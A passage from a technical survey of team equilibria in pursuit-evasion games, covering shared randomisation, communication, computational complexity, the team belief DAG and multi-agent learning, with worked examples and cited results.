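The pursuers need less shared randomness than that. One secret toss of a fair coin is enough if they can also randomise privately. On heads, the first pursuer goes to A, and the second goes to B with probability 1/3 and to C with probability 2/3. On tails, the second pursuer goes to B, and the first goes to A with probability 1/3 and to C with probability 2/3. The team catches an evader at A with probability 1 on heads and 1/3 on tails, an average of 2/3. The same holds for B with heads and tails exchanged, and at C the probability is 2/3 either way.

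The team could add a third member, a spotter, who sees which exit the evader has chosen but cannot make a capture. If the spotter can radio the pursuers before they choose, they catch the evader every time and the value rises to 1. Without a radio, the TMECor value stays at 2/3. If the radio fails one time in ten and the pursuers then fall back on their shared draw, the value is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.967.

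With four exits, a shared draw does not help the pursuers. One pursuer can choose between A and B with equal probability, and the other can do the same with C and D. They never choose the same exit, and they catch the evader with probability 1/2, which is the most that two pursuers can guarantee even with a shared draw. The draw helps with three exits because the pursuers cannot divide an odd number of exits equally.

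### When all pursuers must arrive together

Suppose instead that capture requires both pursuers to reach the evader's exit. There are *m* exits, and the first and second pursuers go to exit *i* with probabilities *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ. If they randomise independently, they both arrive there with probability *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. The square root of this product is at most the average of *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, and these averages add to 1 over all exits. At some exit the square root is therefore at most 1/*m*, so the team can guarantee a capture probability of at most 1/*m*². The team achieves this bound if both pursuers choose uniformly.

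With a shared draw, the pursuers can pick one exit at random and go there together, which guarantees capture with probability 1/*m*. They cannot do better, because each combination of moves covers at most one exit. The table compares this game with the one in which a single pursuer is enough.

| Game with two pursuers | Independent (TME) | Shared draw (TMECor) | Spotter with radio (TMECom) |
|---|---|---|---|
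| Three exits, one pursuer is enough | 0.618 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Four exits, one pursuer is enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three exits, both must arrive | 0.111 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Four exits, both must arrive | 0.063 | 0.25 | 1 |

The same argument, with a geometric mean in place of the square root, gives 1/*m*^*k* for *k* independent pursuers who must all arrive. A shared draw still gives 1/*m*, which is larger by a factor of *m*^(*k* − 1). This factor is *m*^(*n* − 2) if *n* counts all the players, including the evader. With three pursuers and ten exits, it is 100.

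Basilico and colleagues prove that no one-shot game with *m* actions per player has a larger ratio, provided that no payoff is negative. The proof applies their reconstruction algorithm to the team's best joint strategy. Suppose this strategy plays some combination of actions with probability *p*. The first pursuer, who keeps the original frequencies, plays their action in it with probability at least *p*. Each of the other *n* − 2 pursuers, who choose uniformly among at most *m* actions, plays theirs with probability at least 1/*m*. The product strategy therefore plays the combination with probability at least *p*/*m*^(*n* − 2). This holds for every combination, so the team keeps at least 1/*m*^(*n* − 2) of the joint strategy's payoff against every evader action.

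In games with many moves, a player may have a different number of actions at each point, so Celli and Gatti express the worst case in terms of the number *L* of possible endings. A shared draw can multiply the value of independent play by *L*/4. Communication can multiply the value of independent play by *L*/2 and the value of a shared draw by √*L*.

A team may also have a random draw that only some of its members see. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies three teammates who must all match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. This is equivalent to a pursuit game with two exits in which all three pursuers must reach the exit the evader chooses. The team succeeds with probability 1/8 if the three choose independently, 1/4 if only two share a draw, and 1/2 if all three do.

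If each pair of the three pursuers shares a separate random number between 0 and 1, the team can succeed with probability about 0.278. Each pursuer sees two of the three numbers and goes to A if both are above 0.347 and to B otherwise. All three go to A if every number is above 0.347, which has probability 0.653³ ≈ 0.278. All three go to B if at least two numbers are low, because each pursuer then sees at least one low number, and this has the same probability. Brice and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better. With four pursuers, the best strategy uses only two of the six pairwise draws, one for each half of the team, and succeeds with probability 1/4.

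### When one pursuer is enough

The exponential loss depends on the pursuers needing each other. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013), in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, study police forces and coast guards that protect the same port but schedule their patrols separately. One patrol at a target is enough to protect it. They prove that if all targets are equally valuable, the ratio is at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, for any number of defenders.

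In terms of exits, the proof starts with the best joint strategy and credits each capture to one pursuer, even if two arrive. Let *c*ᵢ be the probability that pursuer *i* gets the credit at a given exit. The sum of these probabilities, *s*, is the team's probability of capture there. Suppose each pursuer instead chooses an exit independently, with the same probabilities as before. The probability that they all miss is at most the product of the terms 1 − *c*ᵢ, which is at most *e*^(−*s*). The capture probability is therefore at least 1 − *e*^(−*s*), and for *s* up to 1 this is at least (1 − 1/*e*)*s*, or about 63% of *s*. With two pursuers, the product is at most (1 − *s*/2)², so the capture probability is at least 75% of *s*.

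This argument also applies when the evader picks a whole route and each officer guards one edge, because the other officers do not affect whether an officer intercepts a route. Copying each officer's frequencies from the best joint strategy therefore gives a much better guarantee than the reconstruction algorithm, which lost up to 87% of the value on Zhang and An's road networks.

With many pursuers, the loss can come close to a quarter. Jiang and colleagues place *d* defenders along a row of *d* + 1 targets, so that each defender can reach only the two neighboring targets. With a shared draw, they can leave one random target open and protect each target with probability *d*/(*d* + 1), or 0.95 for twenty defenders. Independent defenders cannot guarantee every target a probability of 0.75, however many there are, so twenty of them lose more than a fifth of the value. To protect the first target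 with probability 0.75, the first defender must go there at least half the time, and so can cover the second target at most half the time. The second defender must then go to the second target at least half the time, and so on along the row. The last defender can therefore cover the last target at most half the time, and no other defender can reach it.

The bound requires a zero-sum game. If the attacker's preferences are not the reverse of the defenders', Jiang and colleagues' ratio, the price of miscoordination, can be arbitrarily large. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) treats the team as a single player with imperfect memory, and relates both this ratio and the price of uncorrelation to how much that player loses by forgetting.

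### Average losses

In random games, the average loss is far below the worst case. Basilico and colleagues drew payoffs between 0 and 1 and found that the price of uncorrelation approached about 1.15 in large games with two teammates and one adversary. This may slightly overstate the loss, because they divided by the value of the best product strategy their solver found, which may not have been optimal. Celli and Gatti generated random game trees with the same number of players. In trees with about 2,000 endings, communication was worth on average less than twice as much as a shared draw, although the ratio can in theory exceed 45.

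Random payoffs are a poor model of pursuit, where most combinations of actions fail. If two pursuers must meet at one of ten exits, only one of their hundred combinations catches an evader at a given exit. Random games also rarely contain a payoff of exactly 0, and a ratio looks smaller when even bad outcomes have positive payoffs. In pursuit, too, the ratio depends on the payoff assigned to an escape. If that payoff is −1 instead of 0, the three-exit game is worth 1/3 with a shared draw and 0.236 without, and the ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.41 although the capture probabilities are the same. Among more structured games, Basilico and colleagues found an exception in Bertrand oligopoly, a model of competing firms, where the loss seemed to grow with the number of actions.

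More realistic games give mixed results. Jiang and colleagues simulated two patrol boats on a map of the port of Boston, with target values drawn at random in games that were not zero-sum. The average ratio was at most 1.038 when the targets had similar values, but rose to 1.434 when the targets that both boats could reach were much more attractive to the attacker than the rest.

Failing to plan together did more harm than lacking a shared draw. When one agency committed to its best schedule as though the other did not exist, and the second then adapted to it, the average ratio reached 3.35 in the worse of the two orders. Jiang and colleagues explain this with two defenders and two groups of *k* targets. Each defender can protect either one whole group or any single target in the other group, so together they can protect everything. But a defender who plans alone tries to protect every target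 equally by dividing the time evenly among *k* + 1 schedules, and the second defender then does the same. With *k* = 9, each target is protected only 19% of the time.

Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, study a team of travellers on a road network where an adversary controls interceptors, which delay travellers or charge tolls but cannot block roads. Suppose three travellers choose among ten separate roads of equal length, and the team pays once for each road it uses. With a shared draw, they all take the same random road. If they choose independently, they use 10 × (1 − 0.9³) = 2.71 different roads on average, so their expected cost is 2.71 times as high. This is far below the ratio of 100 for three pursuers who must all reach the same one of ten exits. Orzech and Rinard prove that, in general, the ratio is at most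 the number of travellers, and also at most the smallest number of road segments whose removal would cut the start off from the destination.

### Two people looking for each other

Game theorists studied joint randomisation in search games in the 1990s. *A rendezvous-evasion game on discrete locations with joint randomization* (Lim, 1997) gives the first solution of a game in which two teammates search for each other while an enemy searches for them. The team is the hunted side. The three players start at different places among *n* identical locations and have no shared labels for the locations. At each step, every player may stay or move to any other location. The game ends when at least two players are in the same place, and the enemy wins if it is one of them.

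The teammates may randomise jointly. In his doctoral thesis, *Problems in rendezvous search*, Lim (1996) proves that with three locations the enemy wins with probability 47/76, or about 0.6184. (This is close to the value of the three-exit game for independent pursuers only by coincidence.) If all the players also know a common circular order of the locations, the probability falls to 5/9. A common frame of reference therefore helps a team that already has a shared draw, even though the enemy has the same frame. Lim also considered a rule that makes everyone announce their move after each step, which helped the team or made no difference in every case he examined.

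### If the evader learns the draw

*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes randomness that is private to one player, public to both sides, or shared within a team but hidden from its opponents. Brice and colleagues show that public randomness does not help the team. An evader who sees the draw can respond separately to each outcome, so the team's guarantee is the average of its guarantees over the outcomes. At least one outcome gives a guarantee no lower than this average, so the pursuers could do as well without the draw by always using their strategies for that outcome and randomising independently. With a public draw, the value of the three-exit game therefore falls back to 0.618.

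This assumes that the pursuers know about the leak. If they do not, they can do much worse, and the two strategies, which are equally good while the draw is secret, give different results. An evader who learns which pair of exits the pursuers have drawn goes to the third exit and always escapes. With the coin strategy, an evader who learns the toss still does not know the pursuers' private choices, and the pursuers succeed with probability 1/3.

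Whether a shared draw is worth using depends on the probability *q* that the evader learns it. Drawing a pair guarantees (1 − *q*) × 2/3, which beats independent play only if *q* is below about 7%. The coin strategy guarantees 2/3 − *q*/3, which beats independent play if *q* is below about 15%. If both pursuers must reach one of ten exits, a shared draw guarantees (1 − *q*)/10 and independent play guarantees 1/100, so the draw is better if *q* is below 90%.

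Orzech and Rinard mention eavesdropping as a reason a team might have no shared randomness. In a long chase, the pursuers may be able to create some without sending messages. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) discusses a model by Gossner and Tomala, called secret correlation, in which a team without an explicit shared source of randomness plays repeatedly against an adversary and the players observe past moves imperfectly. If two pursuers can see each other and the evader cannot see them, they can use a random turn by one of them as the shared draw for their next moves.

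## Pursuers who plan together but see different things

A pursuer cannot learn from a shared random draw what another has just seen. If one pursuer spots the evader and cannot tell the others, the best the team can do is play its TMECor.

### A player who forgets

In a simple example, the evader first goes to a square on the west or east side of town, then to one of the two exits on that side: A or B in the west, C or D in the east. Two pursuers wait in the centre, one step from every exit, and choose their exits at the same time as the evader. One of them, the lookout, sees which square the evader went to, but the other, the partner, does not, and the two cannot talk. They capture the evader if at least one of them chooses the same exit.

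The lookout has two information sets, "evader in the west" and "evader in the east". The partner has only one, because both situations look the same to them. Each pursuer in this chase has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen or done. Formally, a player has perfect recall if all positions in the same information set share the same history of that player's earlier information sets and moves.

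The two pursuers can be treated as a single player who moves first for the lookout and then for the partner. This player knows the evader's side when choosing the lookout's exit, but must choose the partner's exit as if they had forgotten both the side and the lookout's move. A team without radios is therefore equivalent to one player with imperfect recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* shows that the equivalence also holds in reverse, since assigning each of a forgetful player's information sets to a different person produces a team. The paper assumes that everyone always knows how many moves the players have made, which in a pursuit requires only a clock.

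With a radio, both pursuers know the side and can cover both of its exits, so they always catch the evader. Without one, every joint plan leaves at least one exit open, because the partner can help on only one side of town. These four plans each leave a different exit open:

| Partner | Lookout, evader in the west | Lookout, evader in the east | Open exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| A | B | D | C |
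| C | B | D | A |
| C | A | D | B |

If the team draws one of the four at random, it catches the evader with probability 3/4. An evader who picks a side and an exit at random prevents the team from doing better, so 3/4 is the TMECor value. Pursuers who randomise independently can guarantee only 2/3. To do so, the partner goes to A or C with equal probability, and two thirds of the time the lookout goes to whichever of B and D is on the evader's side.

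The shared draw thus fixes only half of the forgetting. The partner knows from the plan where the lookout would go on each side, but still does not know which side it is. In *Ex ante coordination in team games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In one, the partner lacks only the teammate's move, and a coin tossed beforehand makes the team as strong as a player with perfect recall. In the other, a teammate has seen a move by the adversary, and the team cannot share that information through a plan made in advance.

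Pursuers who cannot talk privately during play can still signal through moves that everyone sees, and a random draw known only to the team can hide the meaning from the evader. In an example from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, one teammate sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. The other teammate and the adversary each guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate's guess is right and the adversary's is wrong. Without a shared draw, the team wins a quarter of the time. If the teammates share a secret coin toss that determines whether the announcement is true or false, the second teammate always guesses correctly, the adversary learns nothing, and the team wins half the time.

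### Why the usual compact description fails

The sequence form is a compact description of a mixed strategy for a player with perfect recall. For each sequence of the player's own moves, it gives the probability that the player makes all of them when given the chance. At each information set, the values for the sequences that add one possible next move must sum to the value for the sequence that led there. These constraints are linear, and their number grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. This description is sufficient because, by Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can achieve as much by randomising at each decision as by randomising over whole plans.

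The team has no such description. Four different team sequences lead to the partner's information set, one for each exit the lookout may have chosen, so there is no single total that the partner's probabilities should add up to. Letting the team randomise separately at each information set does not help, because the pursuers would then act independently. Suppose the evader is in the west and the team is equally likely to use "partner to A, lookout to B" and "partner to B, lookout to A". Both exits are then always covered. If the pursuers choose A and B equally often but independently, they go to the same exit half the time and cover each exit with probability only 3/4. An average of two independent strategies may therefore be one that independent pursuers cannot play, so their set of strategies is not convex.

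Randomising over whole joint plans restores convexity. Farina and colleagues prove that it adds the missing averages and nothing else. The minimax theorem then applies again, but the number of plans can be very large. The example has 16 joint plans. If the town had 20 sides with two exits each, the lookout would need an instruction for every side, and there would be 2²⁰ × 40, or about 42 million, joint plans, even though the game tree would have only 3,200 endings.

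Farina and colleagues also describe a team strategy by one number for each possible ending of the game, the probability that the team's moves allow that ending. This keeps the number of unknowns small, but the number of constraints may be exponential. In the two-sided town, a few constraints are enough, because the only requirement is that the partner's probability of choosing each exit be the same whichever side the evader is on.

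The same idea fails when both pursuers have private information. Suppose each privately sees a red or green light and then goes left or right. They want to go different ways if both lights are green and the same way otherwise. An imaginary strategy that always achieves this, with each pursuer going left half the time in every case, satisfies every constraint of the kind just described, because neither pursuer's frequencies depend on the other's light. But no plan can achieve it, because pursuers who go the same way in the three cases with at least one red light must also do so when both lights are green. Any real strategy therefore succeeds in at most three of the four cases on average, and a correct description needs further constraints to exclude the imaginary one.

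### How hard the problem is

*Team Belief DAG* proves NP-hardness using only two teammates and no adversary. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Chance picks a clause. One teammate sees it and names one of its variables. The other sees only the variable and declares it true or false, and the team wins if this makes the clause true. The second teammate's plan assigns a truth value to every variable, so the team's best chance of winning equals the largest share of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Even approximating this share to within some fixed error is NP-hard.

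For pursuers, the evader's strategy can take the place of chance. Even if the team knows exactly how the evader will randomise, finding its best joint plan is therefore NP-hard. The complexity of the full game depends on whether the other side is also a team:

| | Team against one evader | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| TMECor | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| TME | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

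These classes describe the problem of deciding whether the team's value is at least *v* or below *v* − *ε*. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time given instant answers to NP problems. Against a single evader, the TME and the TMECor are thus in the same class, and the higher class for the TME applies only to games between two teams. Celli and Gatti describe finding a TMECor strategy as FNP-hard, the equivalent of NP-hard for problems that require a solution instead of a yes or no. This hardness holds both for two teammates with many information sets each and for many teammates with one each.

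The running times in all these results are relative to the size of the game tree. In a pursuit, the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, so even a method that is fast by this measure may be too slow for a long chase.

### Adding one joint plan at a time

An optimal team strategy may need only a few of the possible plans. Celli and Gatti prove that some TMECor uses no more joint plans than the evader has sequences. The evader in the two-sided town has seven sequences, counting the empty one, and four plans were enough. The hard part is to find the right plans. Column generation does this with a version of the double oracle method that adds plans only for the team:

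1. Start with an evader who chooses uniformly at every decision.
2. Find the joint plan that does best against this evader, and put it on a list.
3. Use linear programming to solve the game in which the team may use only the plans on the list and the evader may do anything. This gives a strategy for each side.
4. Find the joint plan that does best against the evader's new strategy. If it does no better than the current value, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 3.

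In the two-sided town, suppose the method first finds a plan that leaves D open. The evader then always goes to D, so the team's guarantee is 0. The best reply is any plan that covers D, for example one that leaves C open. Once the team has both plans, the evader chooses between C and D, and the guarantee rises to 1/2. Adding a plan that leaves B open raises it to 2/3, and adding one that leaves A open raises it to 3/4. The evader now chooses uniformly among the four exits and no plan beats 3/4, so the method stops after using 4 of the 16 plans.

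Steps 2 and 4 contain the NP-hard problem. Celli and Gatti solve it as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each ending of the game, which can be "yes" only if every pursuer makes the moves required to reach that ending. Approximating the best response is also hard. They prove that the share of the optimum a fast algorithm can guarantee falls exponentially with the depth of the tree. In trees 15 moves deep, that share is at most (7/8)⁵, or about 51%.

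Farina and colleagues avoid solving the restricted game in step 3. They rewrite the original game so that the team starts by secretly choosing a complete plan for one pursuer. With that plan fixed, the other pursuer acts alone and has perfect recall. The rewritten game is an ordinary two-player game, but it has one branch for every plan of the first pursuer, so their algorithm, fictitious team-play, never builds the whole game. In each round, the team finds a best response to the average of the evader's past strategies, and the evader then finds a best response to the team's average. The averages converge to a TMECor.

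Fictitious team-play has the advantage of giving a usable answer early. In three-player Kuhn poker, a very small card game, column generation took 2 hours and 50 minutes to solve the version with seven card ranks. Fictitious team-play took four seconds to reach a point where neither side could gain more than 10% of the payoff range by changing strategy, and about six and a half minutes to reach 1%. With five ranks, however, column generation solved the game in two minutes, while fictitious team-play took nine minutes to get within 0.5%.

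Later work improved column generation. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) adds a seeding phase that can put several strategies on the list before the main loop begins. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022) reports a version more than ten times as fast as its predecessor in some games. Larger teams remain a problem because the number of joint strategies grows exponentially with the number of players, as *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) notes. Learning methods such as Team-PSRO therefore replace the exact best response with a trained one.

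### Tracking what the team commonly knows

The team belief DAG turns the forgetful player into one who forgets nothing, an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the pursuers know in common. Because the right move may depend on what a pursuer has privately seen, the coordinator issues a prescription, which gives one move for each information set the pursuer might be in. The pursuer then makes the move for the information set it is actually in. The pursuers need no messages during the chase, since they can jointly sample the coordinator's whole strategy beforehand and each work out the prescriptions alone.

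The coordinator's knowledge at any time is a belief, meaning a set of positions in the game tree that might be the true one. The construction works like this:

1. Begin with the belief that contains only the starting position.
2. For each possible prescription, list all the positions that could come next.
3. Link two listed positions if some present or future information set of a pursuer contains continuations of both. The team cannot rely on all its members to tell such positions apart later.
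4. Split the list into groups of positions connected by links. The team will commonly know which group contains the true position, so each group is a new belief.
5. If the same belief has come up before, reuse it instead of making a copy. Continue until the game ends.

Different paths can lead to the same belief, so the result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links without loops, rather than a tree.

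In the two-sided town, the partner's information set contains continuations of both "west" and "east", so these two positions form one belief. A prescription for the lookout assigns an exit to each side, so there are four possible prescriptions. Each leads to a belief in which the partner can choose among four exits, which makes 16 combinations. If the partner could see the side, west and east would be separate beliefs, and the coordinator could deal with them one at a time. In the town with 20 sides, this would reduce the number of combinations from 42 million to 1,600.

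The size of the DAG depends mainly on the information complexity, *k*. Given what the team commonly knows, *k* is the largest number of information sets that could be some pursuer's most recent one. In the two-sided town, *k* is 3, with two information sets for the lookout and one for the partner. For a game tree with *H* nodes and at most *b* moves per decision, the DAG has at most *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1) edges. This bound can be very loose. The example's tree has 55 nodes and *b* is 4, so the bound is 34,375, but the DAG has only 106 edges.

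Standard algorithms for two-player games can then solve the game on the DAG. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which plays the game repeatedly and, at each decision, shifts probability towards moves that would have done better. The table compares CFR with the 2022 version of column generation on three-player games where two players team up against the third. Leduc poker is slightly larger than Kuhn poker, and in liar's dice the players bid on dice they cannot all see. Both methods stopped within 0.1% of the payoff range.

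| Game | *k* | Nodes in the tree | Building the DAG | Solving with CFR | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets | 4 | 1,299,005 | 18 s | 11 s | over 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 8 | 524,225 | 63 s | 23 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet | 10 | 98,606 | 16 s | 1 s | 7 min 23 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 16 | 8,401 | 66 s | 5 s | 0.2 s |
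| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 24 | 33,001 | out of memory | none | 0.8 s |

The number of private possibilities matters far more than the size of the game. The DAG performs much better than column generation when *k* is small, but it fails on a modest tree when *k* is 24. Column generation can handle a large *k* because it never lists all the prescriptions.

*k* is likely to be large when pursuers have no radios. Suppose two pursuers always know each other's positions, but each privately sees one of two things at each step, such as "evader in view" or "nothing". After ten steps, each pursuer has up to 1,024 possible histories of sightings, so *k* can reach 2,048. With five moves per decision, the bound contains the factor 6²⁰⁴⁹. In poker, by contrast, players receive most of their private information in the deal, and *k* does not keep growing as they bet.

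### An evader who sees everything

Work on pursuit graphs with a hidden evader usually avoids this problem by letting the pursuers share what they see. *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does so in a game that otherwise heavily favours the evader. The pursuers know where the evader starts but afterwards see it only when it is within a set distance of at least one of them. The evader always sees the whole board and learns the pursuers' next move before choosing its own.

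Their method builds on the queue-based algorithm for games with full sight, whose step counts *D* can be too high when the players move simultaneously. Lu and colleagues prove that *D* is exact when the evader learns the pursuers' move first. From a position with *D* = 8, for instance, pursuers with full sight can then always capture the evader within eight steps, and the evader can always avoid capture for seven.

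When the evader is out of sight, the pursuers keep a set of vertices where it might be. At each step they add all the neighbours of those vertices, then remove every vertex they can currently see. If they spot the evader, the set shrinks to the vertex it occupies.

A street has vertices 1 to 7. The evader was last seen at 5, and a pursuer at 1 can see two vertices in each direction. The pursuer moves to 2. The evader could now be at 4, 5 or 6, but the pursuer sees that 4 is empty, so the set of possible positions is {5, 6}. The pursuer then moves to 3. The evader could now be anywhere in {4, 5, 6, 7}, but the pursuer can see as far as 5 and finds 4 and 5 empty, so the set becomes {6, 7}.

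The pursuers can also assign a probability to each vertex. Because the evader's strategy is unknown, Lu and colleagues assume that the evader picks each available move with equal probability. After the first step, vertices 5 and 6 are equally likely. An evader now at 6 could have been at either vertex, but one now at 7 must have been at 6, so the probabilities are 2/3 for vertex 6 and 1/3 for vertex 7.

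The pursuers can use this information cautiously, by picking the move that minimises the largest *D* over all the places the evader might go, or they can minimise the average *D*, weighting each place by its probability. Both strategies are heuristics, because *D* assumes that the pursuers will see the evader from the next step on. The averaging strategy did better on all ten test maps, with success rates of 36% to 94%, compared with 24% to 73% for the cautious one. Lu and colleagues explain that when the evader could be almost anywhere, the cautious strategy tends to make the pursuers stay where they are.

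In these tests, two pursuers with a sight range of two edges had 128 steps to get next to the evader. The evader used the optimal strategy against pursuers with full sight. Sight range made a large difference, and the averaging strategy succeeded every time once the range exceeded five edges.

Recalculating *D* whenever a road closes is too slow for real-time use, taking over two minutes on a graph of 1,000 vertices. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose the pursuers' moves on any map. They trained it on 300 maps against evaders that used *D*, with a bonus for imitating the pursuit strategies based on *D*. The network takes less than a hundredth of a second per move on a graphics processor. The table gives success rates on six of the ten test maps, none of which were used in training.

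| Map | Averaging strategy, full-sight optimal evader | Network, same evader | Network, evader trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard board | 63% | 76% | 73% |
| Times Square | 69% | 95% | 27% |
| Eiffel Tower | 94% | 100% | 55% |
| The Bund | 57% | 25% | 23% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 48% | 38% | 10% |

The network captured the evader more often than the averaging strategy on seven of the ten maps and less often on three, so its gain in speed sometimes comes with fewer captures. It did far better than pursuers trained on the test maps themselves with PSRO, a learning method that repeatedly adds trained best responses to each side's list of strategies. Against the full-sight optimal evader, the PSRO pursuers succeeded at most 24% of the time on eight of the ten maps.

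This evader is optimal against pursuers who can see it, but the last column shows that it is not the worst case. An evader that trained against the network could learn to exploit the pursuers' limited sight, which cut the network's success rate around Times Square from 95% to 27%. The 27% is an upper bound on the network's worst-case utility against evaders who see everything, since a better-trained evader might lower it further.

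These results depend on how well the pursuers track the evader. On the Scotland Yard board, the network's success against the trained evader rose from 73% to 99% when the pursuers updated their probabilities with the evader's actual strategy. It fell to 34% when they updated only every second step.

### What radio contact changes

In *R2PS*, a sighting by one pursuer immediately updates the set of possible evader positions that both pursuers share. They always have the same information about the evader, so they face a TMECom problem. If they could not communicate, each would keep a separate set. A pursuer that saw nothing would also have to consider what the other might have seen, how the other would respond, and what the other would expect it to do.

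Radio contact turns a TMECor problem into a TMECom problem if every sighting reaches every pursuer before the next move, the pursuers can also share their random choices, and the evader can't listen in or jam the signal. Celli and Gatti then give all the pursuers the same information by splitting their information sets according to everything the team has seen and done. This takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the tree. The team now has perfect recall, so the sequence form and linear programming can be used again.

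Most pursuit software assumes contact of this kind. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) is a recent example with two pursuers. One flies above the buildings and has a wide view. The other moves at the evader's level and sees less, but is the only one who can intercept the evader. They continuously share their positions, headings and anything they know about the evader's location, and the paper models them as a single team with one history of observations.

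The assumption is reasonable for police with working radios, and it saves a great deal of computation. Pursuers who share everything can keep one list of possible evader positions, with at most one entry per vertex, and use methods designed for two players. The problem is still hard. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that planning with limited sight is PSPACE-hard even against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

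No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed a TMECor on a pursuit graph. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* mentions security games with several defenders as an application, but all its experiments use card or dice games. A practical first case might be pursuers who share sightings by radio after a short delay. If each sighting in the ten-step example reached the other pursuer one step late, only the latest sighting would be private. Then *k* would be at most 4, and the factor in the size bound would fall from 6²⁰⁴⁹ to 6⁵, or 7,776. The game tree would still grow exponentially with the length of the chase.

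## Why learning to beat the evader and learning to coordinate interfere

Exact methods fail on large road networks because there are too many positions or plans to list. Researchers often use reinforcement learning instead, in which a program plays the game many times and shifts probability towards moves that brought higher payoffs. Pursuers trained this way must learn to be unpredictable to the evader while coordinating their moves with one another. Zhuang and colleagues list this mixture of competition and cooperation among the main challenges of urban network security games.

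The designer has to decide who changes strategy at each step. Pursuers who learn separately can get stuck at a strategy profile that they could improve only by changing strategies together. A single learner that controls the whole team can make any joint change, but with four pursuers and five moves each, it has to evaluate 625 joint moves in every position.

### Separate learners and a joint learner

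Iterated linear programming, which improves one pursuer's strategy at a time, has already shown how separate learners can get stuck. In the three-exit game, it starts from uniform play and stays at 5/9, although a joint strategy would give 2/3. It can't improve because any exit that one pursuer visited less often would become the evader's best choice.

Separate learners might still find a joint improvement by chance through random exploration. Suppose four pursuers must each switch to a particular move at the same time. If each explores 10% of the time and then picks one of five moves at random, all four make the right switch together with probability 0.02⁴, or about once in six million rounds.

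A joint learner treats the right combination as a single action, so a random try has a 1 in 625 chance of finding it. But the learner has to estimate a payoff for every combination in each position, and ten pursuers would have almost ten million combinations.

### What makes the learning signal unreliable

Separate learners also face a problem that keeps changing, because each treats the others as part of its environment while they are learning too. Suppose the pursuers are at exits A and B and the evader is at C. Each pursuer learns that it should move to C. If both do, they leave A and B open, and the evader learns to go to A. Both pursuers then move to A, the evader moves again, and the second pursuer never contributes anything.

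A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which pursuer earned it. Suppose four pursuers choose among the three exits at random. Any one of them makes a difference only if the other three all miss the evader, which has probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. In the other 70% of rounds, the team succeeds whatever that pursuer does, so the pursuer gets the same reward for a useful move as for a useless one. Working out how much each team member contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

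A common remedy is to train with a centralised critic, as *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) does. The critic is a network that predicts the team's payoff. During training, its input can include everything the pursuers observe, and the pursuers do without it in the real game. Suppose a pursuer turned left and failed only because the evader was already out of reach. A critic whose input included the evader's position would have predicted the failure, so the pursuer does not learn to avoid turning left.

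COMA, another method with such a critic, also subtracts from each payoff the average payoff over the pursuer's own possible moves, with its teammates' moves held fixed. Suppose two pursuers who choose uniformly end up at A and B, and the evader is at A. The pursuer at B gets no credit, because the team would have succeeded wherever it went. The pursuer at A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. This removes much of the noise, but it still only measures the effect of changing one pursuer's move at a time. If everyone in the three-exit game plays uniformly, the average credit for every exit is zero, so even perfect credit assignment leaves the team's success rate at 5/9.

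Even a team that coordinates well may be tuned too closely to one evader. Against an evader who picks exits A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the team does best by always covering C and one other exit, say A. This succeeds with probability 0.7, slightly more than the 2/3 it would get by choosing among the three pairs of exits with equal probability. But an evader who notices the pattern can escape every time by going to B.

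### Why gradient learning may not settle

The penny game, a chase with two exits in which capture needs both pursuers, shows how the wish to coordinate can upset randomisation. Let the pursuers go to A with probabilities 1/2 + *a*₁ and 1/2 + *a*₂, and the evader with probability 1/2 + *b*. The capture probability is then

1/4 + *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*(*a*₁ + *a*₂)

In gradient descent-ascent, every player repeatedly shifts its probabilities a little in the direction that helps it most. Here the first pursuer changes *a*₁ in proportion to *a*₂ + *b*, the second changes *a*₂ in proportion to *a*₁ + *b*, and the evader lowers *b* in proportion to *a*₁ + *a*₂. The last term of the formula represents the contest with the evader, which makes the two sides circle around the equilibrium at zero. The term *a*₁*a*₂ rewards the pursuers for leaning the same way, so each reinforces the other's lean and the circles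 grow.

The table follows the process with a step size of 0.1. The pursuers start with a slight preference for A.

| Step | Each pursuer's probability of A | Evader's probability of A | Capture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
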